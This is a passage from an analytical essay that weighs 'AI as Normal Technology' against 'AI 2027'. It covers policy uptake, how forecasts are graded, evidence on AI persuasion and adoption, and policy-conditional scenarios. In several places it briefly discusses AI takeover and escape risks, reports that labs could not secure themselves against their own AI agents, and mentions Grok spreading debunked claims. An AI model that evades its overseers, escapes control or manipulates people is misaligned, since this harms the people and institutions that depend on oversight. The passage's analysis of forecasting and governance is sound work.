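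Opponents of the delay could have quoted the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that regulation keeps dangerous uses in check, and supporters could have quoted its criticism of "high-risk" categories. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that labelling a whole field such as insurance as high-risk may be a mistake, because the field includes both automated decisions about people and software that only reads scanned forms. They also say that concerns about the existing rules being too onerous are credible.

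The delay shows that a limit the forecast relied on was weaker than it looked. AI may still not spread faster in Europe, because laws on medical devices and data protection continue to apply, and firms may hesitate for longer if they don't know what their eventual duties will be.

### Governments that treat AI as an ordinary technology

Australia offers a closer match with the essay's approach. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, urged the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, as Information Age reported. In its final advice, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (December 2025), the commission recommended that governments first check whether existing law covers a harm, then try to adapt that law or write rules that apply to any technology, and pass AI-specific rules only as a last resort.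 It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, but stressed how uncertain this was.

This approach keeps the older limits in force, so it fits the idea that officials who see AI as ordinary will help keep its spread orderly. It also shows how these officials might relax too much. According to Startup Daily's *The Productivity Commission wants a light touch on AI regulation*, the interim report argued that social norms and market pressure also reduce the risk of harm. They do reduce it, but not automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries in which competition lowered safety until regulators made firms bear the cost.

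The Gradient Institute (2025), an Australian research organisation, objected that the Commission was applying conventional governance to a fundamentally unconventional technology. It accepted that this approach works for some forms of AI, but thought advanced AI was an exception, partly because nobody knows how its abilities will develop. The Institute and the Commission disagreed in much the same way as Alexander and the Princeton authors. This similarity doesn't show that the Commission took its position from the essay, since governments have long applied existing law to new technologies.

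The same difficulty applies to Michael Barr's speech. He set out three scenarios, in which AI spreads gradually, spreads very fast or stalls, and said that research so far best fitted the first, with AI as "a normal early-stage general-purpose technology". Economists have written about general-purpose technologies since at least 1995, so the phrase is weak evidence that he had the essay in mind. His subject was jobs and productivity, not how strictly to regulate AI. He also warned that adoption might be much faster than for earlier technologies, leaving workers and businesses less time to adapt.

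In Washington, the case for light regulation has relied on the race with China. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety soon after taking office, before the essay came out. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 recommendations meant to spur AI and keep America ahead. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, sometimes sounded like Narayanan and Kapoor. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought people remained firmly in control of AI and that others had exaggerated the threat to jobs. But Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* that in January 2026 he was warning that pessimism might make America lose the race. A government can dismiss fears of a takeover and still want AI to spread as fast as possible, whereas the slow forecast depends on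 AI spreading gradually.

### People who used the essay itself

The most direct evidence of influence concerns companies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that they have talked with many people responsible for AI strategy in various industries. These people already held views much like those in *AI as Normal Technology*, but the hype had made them doubt themselves, and the essay gave them a framework that supported their intuitions. If they then returned to their original pace of adoption, the essay made its own forecast slightly more accurate. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, and they don't say how many firms were involved or what any of them did next.

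Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu discussed "AI as Normal Technology" in the *New York Times*. They used its forecast of slow change to argue for faster diffusion of AI, and wanted Silicon Valley to worry less about superhuman AI and more about putting existing AI to use.

Derek Thompson said he could understand a plan to treat AI as normal and let Nvidia export powerful chips to China, or a plan to treat it as abnormal and restrict what companies sell. Kapoor and Narayanan quote this passage in their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson's link between the "normal" view and chip exports was reasonable, since the original essay argued against nonproliferation. In the reply, Kapoor and Narayanan took a milder position than in the essay, calling the chip controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree.

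None of these cases shows that the essay changed a law or a regulator's decision. Its influence could also be hard to see, because private advice leaves little public record. Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he and Kapoor have long advised policymakers.

### Whether the title encourages complacency

Critics worry that people who hear that AI is normal will conclude that they needn't do much about it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reading, writing in the guide that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along". Because powerful technologies have effects that nobody foresees, they think institutions must be ready to react quickly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Narayanan told Persuasion that policymakers should take AI seriously, and that even normal policymaking is often too slow. By his estimate,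 social media affected society on a massive scale for well over a decade before research and policy caught up.

He also thinks forecasts of rapid change can discourage useful work. If AI were about to take most people's jobs within a year or two, retraining them would be pointless, and anything smaller than a universal basic income would seem inadequate. Someone who believes this might neglect ordinary measures that would help if the change took twenty years.

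Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a demanding policy. In their 2026 essay, they write that resilience requires governments to pass laws, fund defences, build warning systems and quickly get information to the people who need it. This involves far more people than restricting a few AI companies.

Complacency would badly hurt resilience because resilience needs thousands of officials and managers to spend money on threats that may never reach them, whereas a president can restrict companies with an order. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it would be good if fear of AI made governments take neglected dangers such as pandemics more seriously. A title that lowers the alarm makes it harder to win support for their own programme.

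The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), also agreed with much of the argument but feared that the word "normal" would suggest that AI behaves in familiar ways. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions on all sorts of subjects with debunked claims about a genocide of white farmers in South Africa. Zuckerman notes that for decades programmers expected people to make the mistakes and computers to follow instructions exactly. A safety inspector who expected AI to fail as older software does might test for the wrong things.

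Watters objects to the word for nearly the opposite reason. To her, it implies that progress is inevitable and that AI is the next thing society must get used to. She asks what changed after Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, and suggests that people may have grown accustomed to the industry's false claims. Her reading is harsh, since the essay explicitly denies that technology determines its own course, and she admits it may be ungenerous. But it shows that readers who want people to resist can take the title as a sign of surrender.

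The title "AI as Normal Technology" confused or annoyed Watters and Zuckerman but did not make them complacent. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the words people use for AI misdirect public concern and derail policy, citing President Trump's wish to rename it "super intelligence". If that is right, "normal" could mislead officials as well. To test this, researchers could give officials the same summary titled either "AI as Normal Technology" or "AI as Technology" and ask how much they would spend on preparing. Without such a test, the idea that the title makes readers complacent remains a plausible guess. The title probably does undermine the paper's advice, mainly among people who read only the title, but nobody has shown that this has done any harm.

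By late 2026, events were affecting the mood more than any title. An apparently AI-aided attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline that November, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which is very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. However, the defences Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind need to be in place before an attack.

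## Judging forecasts that people have acted on

Some of the dates in *AI 2027* have passed, so readers can compare the story with events, but they have to allow for what people did in the meantime. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, and a reader who ignores the pauses may blame the forecasters for other people's decisions. Readers can also already test a few of the narrower forecasts in *AI as Normal Technology*.

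### How AI 2027 has scored

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, found that everything the AI 2027 scenario had timed for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. It put progress about a month behind and acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The scenario was only about four months old in August, so if those four months of predicted events took five months, events were moving at 80% of the predicted pace.

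AI Futures Project graded its own forecast more fully in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number in the story, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the forecast, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Using data up to the end of 2025, it put the overall pace at about 65% of the forecast. It judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, such as coding agents that make large changes on their own.

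| Measure | What the authors forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

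The authors converted the pace into dates by stretching the story's timeline. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

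The result depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numbers concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep one topic from dominating, the authors averaged within each topic first and got 58–66%. Counting all fifteen numbers equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason is sensible, because they are most unsure about how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI. But at 58% of the forecast pace, full coding automation would arrive around April 2028, and at 84% it would arrive around May 2027.

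The lowest score, 17%, was for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software. Nobody can observe uplift directly. After *AI 2027* came out, METR ran a controlled trial in which programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, and the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. They now think uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year.

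An invented example shows how correcting the starting figure changes a forecast's grade. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.6 by the end of the year. She later learns that the true starting figure was 1.1, and the year ends at 1.35. Measured from her original figure, uplift has risen by 0.05 of a predicted 0.3, or 17%. Measured from the true figure, it has risen by 0.25, or 83%. She overestimated the starting level but was nearly right about the rate of increase. The writer of the newsletter Second Thoughts took the real 17% to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the team had predicted, until Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the difference in the comments.

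A similar question arises over METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's 2025 model in which events moved as fast as in the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team had published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published curve, since that is what readers saw. The SWE-bench score has a different flaw, which is that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI reported later in February 2026 that this was true of at least 59% of the 138 problems it had audited, which were chosen because models often failed them.

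*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a self-assessment, but it uses the harsher way of averaging, which counts in its favour. A bigger weakness is that it covers only 2025, the easy part of the forecast. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Good marks for the first are weak evidence for the second. The claims about AI's loyalties can't be graded in the same way because, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out, there is no score for alignment until something goes badly wrong.

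*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in August 2026 and used about 75% to work out dates. At that pace, coding automation would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the rise was real, since by the spring revenue had pulled further ahead of the forecast and valuations had caught up. But the team had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual progress had been far behind, so the new estimate doesn't measure quite the same thing as the old one.

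The team also reported clear misses. It had expected the public to care much more about AI by then, but the survey it used showed no change, and it called this its biggest prediction error. In the story, the Chinese government merges its AI projects, but this doesn't seem to have happened. The team also didn't think that Anthropic and OpenAI had the level of security it had forecast, because the companies couldn't protect themselves against their own AI agents.

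The pace of progress bears on the forecast, but it affects the advice only by changing how much time governments have. The security failure bears on both, because it makes theft and escape more likely and strengthens the case for security rules. China's behaviour also bears on both, because an American official who wants to race because China is racing has less reason to do so if China hasn't yet made the effort the story describes.

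In the latest grading, from November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put progress on this measure five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, progress had been behind the story's schedule on average. The November figure covers only AI's contribution to the speed of progress, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

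The November result also counts against the team's own August forecast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In August the team had been encouraged that three forecasting methods gave similar dates, but methods that share a mistaken assumption can agree and still be wrong.

Mowshowitz thinks the team has now overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He wants plans that would work whether or not one arrives that year. The exact percentage hardly matters for that recommendation, as long as neither outcome is very unlikely.

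### Forecasts that assume full speed

Until August 2026, AI Futures Project hadn't been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but it admitted that its members hadn't thought much about this and that some had assumed the opposite. It decided that all its forecasts would now describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, because it considered this more informative than guessing how likely each kind of slowdown was.

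Forecasts that assume development continues at full speed are more useful to an official who is considering a slowdown. An ordinary forecast already includes a guess about what she will do, so if the forecast date is 2031, she can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the technology is difficult or expects her to intervene.

Acting on a forecast makes it harder to grade. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone after 20 months, but companies pause work for four months and reach it after 28. Without adjusting for the pause, progress ran at 20/28, or 71%, of the forecast pace. If the grader subtracts the pause, the figure is 20/24, or 83%. But real pauses are rarely complete. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while other work went on. The right amount to subtract is therefore between nothing and the whole pause, and a grader who favors the forecaster can subtract more.

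Companies never go as fast as is technically feasible, because they test products, obey laws and run short of money. People who bet on conditional forecasts often call the bet off if the condition fails. On a strict reading, a bet conditional on companies going that fast would always be called off. A forecaster could blame any late result on the companies' caution.

A milestone that arrives before its forecast date is much harder to explain away, because a pause can only delay it. If it arrives early despite a pause, the forecaster underestimated the speed of progress. Events can therefore refute a full-speed forecast more easily when its date is too late than when it is too early. Critics of *AI 2027* mostly expect powerful AI to arrive later than forecast, which is the error that the full-speed condition makes hardest to prove.

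The 2026 pauses have probably had little effect on the grades so far. The team published its August grading two days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, and the November estimate suggests progress has sped up. The pauses will matter more if they grow. *AI 2027* still needs two grades, one for technical speed and one for the whole story, because it was offered as a best guess and included politics. It is fair to allow for the pauses when grading technical speed, but not when grading the whole story, because nobody in the story slows down before the vote in October 2027 and the companies that paused in 2026 departed from it.

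### The essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in April 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

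The essay's objection to using charitable giving as a test holds against a study that reports only how much people gave to an AI, but it is weaker against a study that compares the AI with professional canvassers. If people gave mainly because they were generous, they would have given about as much to the canvassers. They gave three times as much to the AI, which suggests that it was doing something the professionals couldn't.

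Donating is still a poor example of acting against one's own interest. A donor loses money but may be glad to have helped, whereas someone who gives a password to a fraudster gains nothing. People are also more wary of fraud than of charities, and the study doesn't show that AI is three times as good at overcoming that wariness. The donation result is evidence against the prediction, because the study used real money and trained competitors, but doesn't refute it. The result does make it less likely that trained people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

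A better test would give people something they clearly want to keep, such as £50. Researchers could have an AI or a trained salesperson try to talk each participant into a bad bet, then refund any losses.

This result affects both the forecast and the recommendation, because the advice to rely on limits outside the AI depends partly on the forecast about persuasion. A bank that requires two employees to approve a transfer has more reason to add a check that nobody can talk their way past, such as a fixed delay on large payments.

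Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting geopolitical events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still led on its continuous contest, ForecastBench, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model. The models were improving steadily and, on that trend, would catch up around November 2026. In contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals also beat the best automated forecasters in 2025, although an AI from the British company Mantic came eighth in an open tournament that summer.

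All this supported the prediction at the time. But the AI systems in these contests are now more than a year old, so the results don't show that people still lead. A narrow win by AI wouldn't settle much either, because many ForecastBench questions are about data series such as prices and temperatures, where fast calculation helps more than it does with an election. The word "meaningfully" also needs a numerical threshold. If both sides agreed now that a lead of 0.01 over a team with simple tools, held for a year, would count, neither could change it later. The outcome would bear on the forecast but hardly at all on the recommendations, because a government has reason to want early warnings and expert regulators whether or not AI predicts elections better than people do.

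### Slow diffusion and a world like 2025

The main forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Two years of data can't confirm that, but they could begin to provide evidence against it. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to answers to the same Census Bureau question that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years. It could get there sooner, because new technologies usually spread faster midway through their adoption than at the start.

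McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Programming shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since they think each step after the invention has its own limit on how fast it can go.

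Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. Kokotajlo argued on Second Thoughts that it reflects what AI can do in the real world, and Lifland argued that it should count for far more than stories about firms struggling with AI. The newsletter's author put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at around $60 billion in the spring of 2026. He called this crazily high for such a young technology but low given the models' test scores. Both points are fair. Revenue shows that many people pay for AI, but not how much they have reorganised their work.

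In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it matters less how many people have access to AI than how many use it, for how long and for what. They reject a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, partly because the service seems to have taken about another year to reach 200 million. Their standard is reasonable but demanding, and critics may wonder what would count as fast diffusion. Their measures would be more convincing if they said in advance what level would change their minds.

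The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on AI spreading quickly inside one company that builds AI, not through the whole economy. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the average estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The staff probably overestimate the speedup, as Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge, and the two surveys had different respondents and weren't a controlled trial. Still, hospitals could take decades to adopt AI while AI companies adopt it within a year, in which case both camps would be right about the kind of diffusion they had in mind.

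If adoption figures show AI spreading slowly, they make the forecast of slow adoption look better, and also the advice that governments should help AI spread, since there is more to gain. The figures are nearly irrelevant to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can use AI without the kind of reorganisation a hospital would need.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few near-term forecasts about the whole world. One is that 2027 will look much like 2025, which is too vague to grade as it stands. By late 2026 most people were doing much the same jobs as in 2025, but AI agents had broken into companies and presidents were discussing superintelligence. Readers could grade the forecast differently depending on whether they looked at employment or the news.

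What happens in 2027 has become a sharper test since November, because Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is unconditional. If companies slow down and 2027 is uneventful, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the year, but nobody will know whether it would have been uneventful without the slowdown.

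### Whether a breakthrough should count against the essay

Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and the model disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange. They predict that AI's effects will be slow even if it keeps improving quickly, so they argue that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

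Defenders of "AI as Normal Technology" are right that one product release is weak evidence. But their general claim that rapid breakthroughs favor neither view holds only if both views make them equally likely. Suppose a reader gives the normal-technology view a 70% chance and the superintelligence view 30%. She thinks a major breakthrough within a year has a 90% chance on the superintelligence view, which depends on such breakthroughs, and a 50% chance on the normal-technology view, which is compatible with either outcome. If the breakthrough comes, her confidence in the normal-technology view should fall to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.27), or about 56%. If it doesn't, her confidence should rise to about 92%. Readers who warmed to the essay after GPT-5 may have overreacted, but they were right to become more confident in it.

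Two remarks in the guide support this reading. The first is the concession about recursive self-improvement, which would certainly be a breakthrough. The second concerns the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, which Narayanan and Kapoor are developing into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform a field. They write that AI reaching those abilities will "much more acutely stress" their theses about barriers to AI's effects. On the most favourable interpretation, a breakthrough should lower confidence a little at once, and much more if the world then changes quickly.

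Such a breakthrough also matters for the recommendations. Someone whose confidence in the essay falls from 70% to 56% may start to favor restricting access to AI over spreading it, even though she still thinks the essay is probably right.

### A separate forecast for each policy

Climate scientists face a similar problem, since future temperatures depend on what governments do. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a best estimate of warming by the end of the century for each of five emissions paths, ranging from 1.4°C above the late nineteenth century on the lowest path to 4.4°C on the highest. The panel didn't say how likely each path was, so a minister can read the estimates without guessing what the scientists expect her to do.

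Researchers can still grade such forecasts afterwards. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections from the 1970s onwards. Ten matched the temperatures that followed. Some of the others failed because their makers had misjudged emissions, and when Hausfather and colleagues corrected for actual emissions, 14 of the 17 matched.

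Kokotajlo's team could do something similar. Its model now simulates the leading AI's training in enough detail to estimate the effect of a policy that reduced the available computing power. The team could publish forecast dates for development at full speed, with a one-year pause, and with a fixed waiting period between models. If companies then slowed down, it could enter the computing power they had actually used and check whether the model gave the right date.

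AI forecasting is less reliable than the climate comparison suggests. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide warms the air far better than anyone understands how computing power leads to dangerous abilities. Governments also rarely adopt policies in the form forecasters imagined. A government might announce a one-year pause, exempt military projects, and end the pause after five months.

A forecast for a policy that nobody adopts can never be checked. If America pauses AI development, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without a pause. A town council can learn from other towns that left their flood walls unrepaired, but there is only one world in which to build superintelligence. If the forecast for the adopted policy proves right, that is some evidence for the other forecasts from the same model, but the evidence is weak if the policies differ in the ways the model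 handles worst.

Forecasters also have to be careful about what "if" means. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, governments probably notice, and there is an 80% chance that they pause. A pause then cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. If it is imaginary, there is only a 10% chance that they pause, and the chance of disaster is 1% whether or not they do.

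| What the forecaster reports | Chance of disaster with a pause | Chance of disaster without one |
|---|---|---|
| The risk in worlds where governments choose to pause, or choose not to | About 36% | About 14% |
| The risk if governments paused, or didn't, whatever they knew | About 21% | About 36% |

In the first row, the risk is more than twice as high with a pause because governments in this example pause mainly when they are in danger, much as people who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't. An official needs the second row. Someone who asks forecasters for the probability of a takeover "if there is a pause" may get either number, so she has to say which question she is asking.

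### Several branches and labelled scenarios

A story with several branches makes the same point in a form that more people will read. *AI 2027* has two, and anyone can grade the part before the split without deciding which ending is right. The website also puts the numerical forecasts in appendices, as Filan told listeners, so a grader can score them separately from the story and its fictional officials.

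Ten decisions with two options each produce 1,024 endings, however, so a branching scenario can include only a few of them. Readers who see two endings may assume that they are equally likely unless the scenario gives their probabilities. Once people choose at the first split, the forecasts in the other branch can no longer be checked, just like a forecast for a policy that was never adopted.

Authors can also label a story by its purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) calls a scenario predictive if it answers the question of what will happen, explorative if it answers what can happen, and normative if it answers how people can reach a particular goal. By these definitions, *AI 2027* is predictive up to the vote and in its race ending. Its slowdown ending is closer to normative, because it was written to reach a chosen goal. *AI 2040* is normative,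 although China's moves in it are predictions.

The last example shows a limit of the labels, since one story can need two. Authors would have to mark individual events, perhaps with margin notes such as "we expect this" or "we want this". Readers may still miss these notes, since some critics took *AI 2027* for a campaign despite its disclaimers.

Titles can also mislead by leaving out a forecast's conditions. The AI Futures Project called its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but the title doesn't mention this. In the same post, the team says that slowing AI down is urgent, so a reader who sees only the title gets an unconditional forecast of something the team hopes people will prevent. Adding "Unless We Slow Down" to the title would have made the condition clear.

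### Indicators agreed in advance

Each side has mostly chosen its own evidence, with Narayanan and Kapoor pointing to flat profits and Kokotajlo to rising revenue. Agreeing on measures beforehand would prevent some of this. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, has run a survey in which people register their forecasts for the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analysed the first round. Respondents had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They had also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Because their forecasts were recorded, they can't easily claim afterwards that events went as they expected.

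Registered forecasts are most useful when the two sides expect different things. Second Thoughts argued that the explosive view and the more cautious one don't differ much in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that plenty of evidence will appear before then but will need careful interpretation, and he worried that people won't change their minds without an obvious sign. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project that looked for such signs by bringing together people who were worried about extinction from AI and people who weren't. After many hours of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants found few questions about the next several years whose answers would close much of that gap.

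Indicators also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified was a leading test of coding when *AI 2027* came out, but within a year it had lost most of its usefulness. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. Uplift is probably the indicator that matters most to Kokotajlo's team, and it is one of the hardest to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would recognise AGI even after someone had built it, and think that measuring present AI better should come before making more predictions.

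Their leaderboard could help, since it would record what AI agents can do now. Someone outside both camps would have to run or check the tests, because a team that chooses the tasks can influence when AI appears to cross a threshold. If companies pause use of their best models for a few months, the indicators will level off, and an observer could mistake the pause for a limit of the technology.

Even a perfect indicator wouldn't determine how to respond to what it measures. The two camps could also agree on a response beforehand. For example, if independent testers found that AI was doing most of a company's research unaided, the company would have to stop until outsiders had examined its safeguards. A rule like this gives the forecasters less to argue about, because it takes effect only when the testers find something. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and people who fear a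 takeover will want it lower than people who fear losing a cure.
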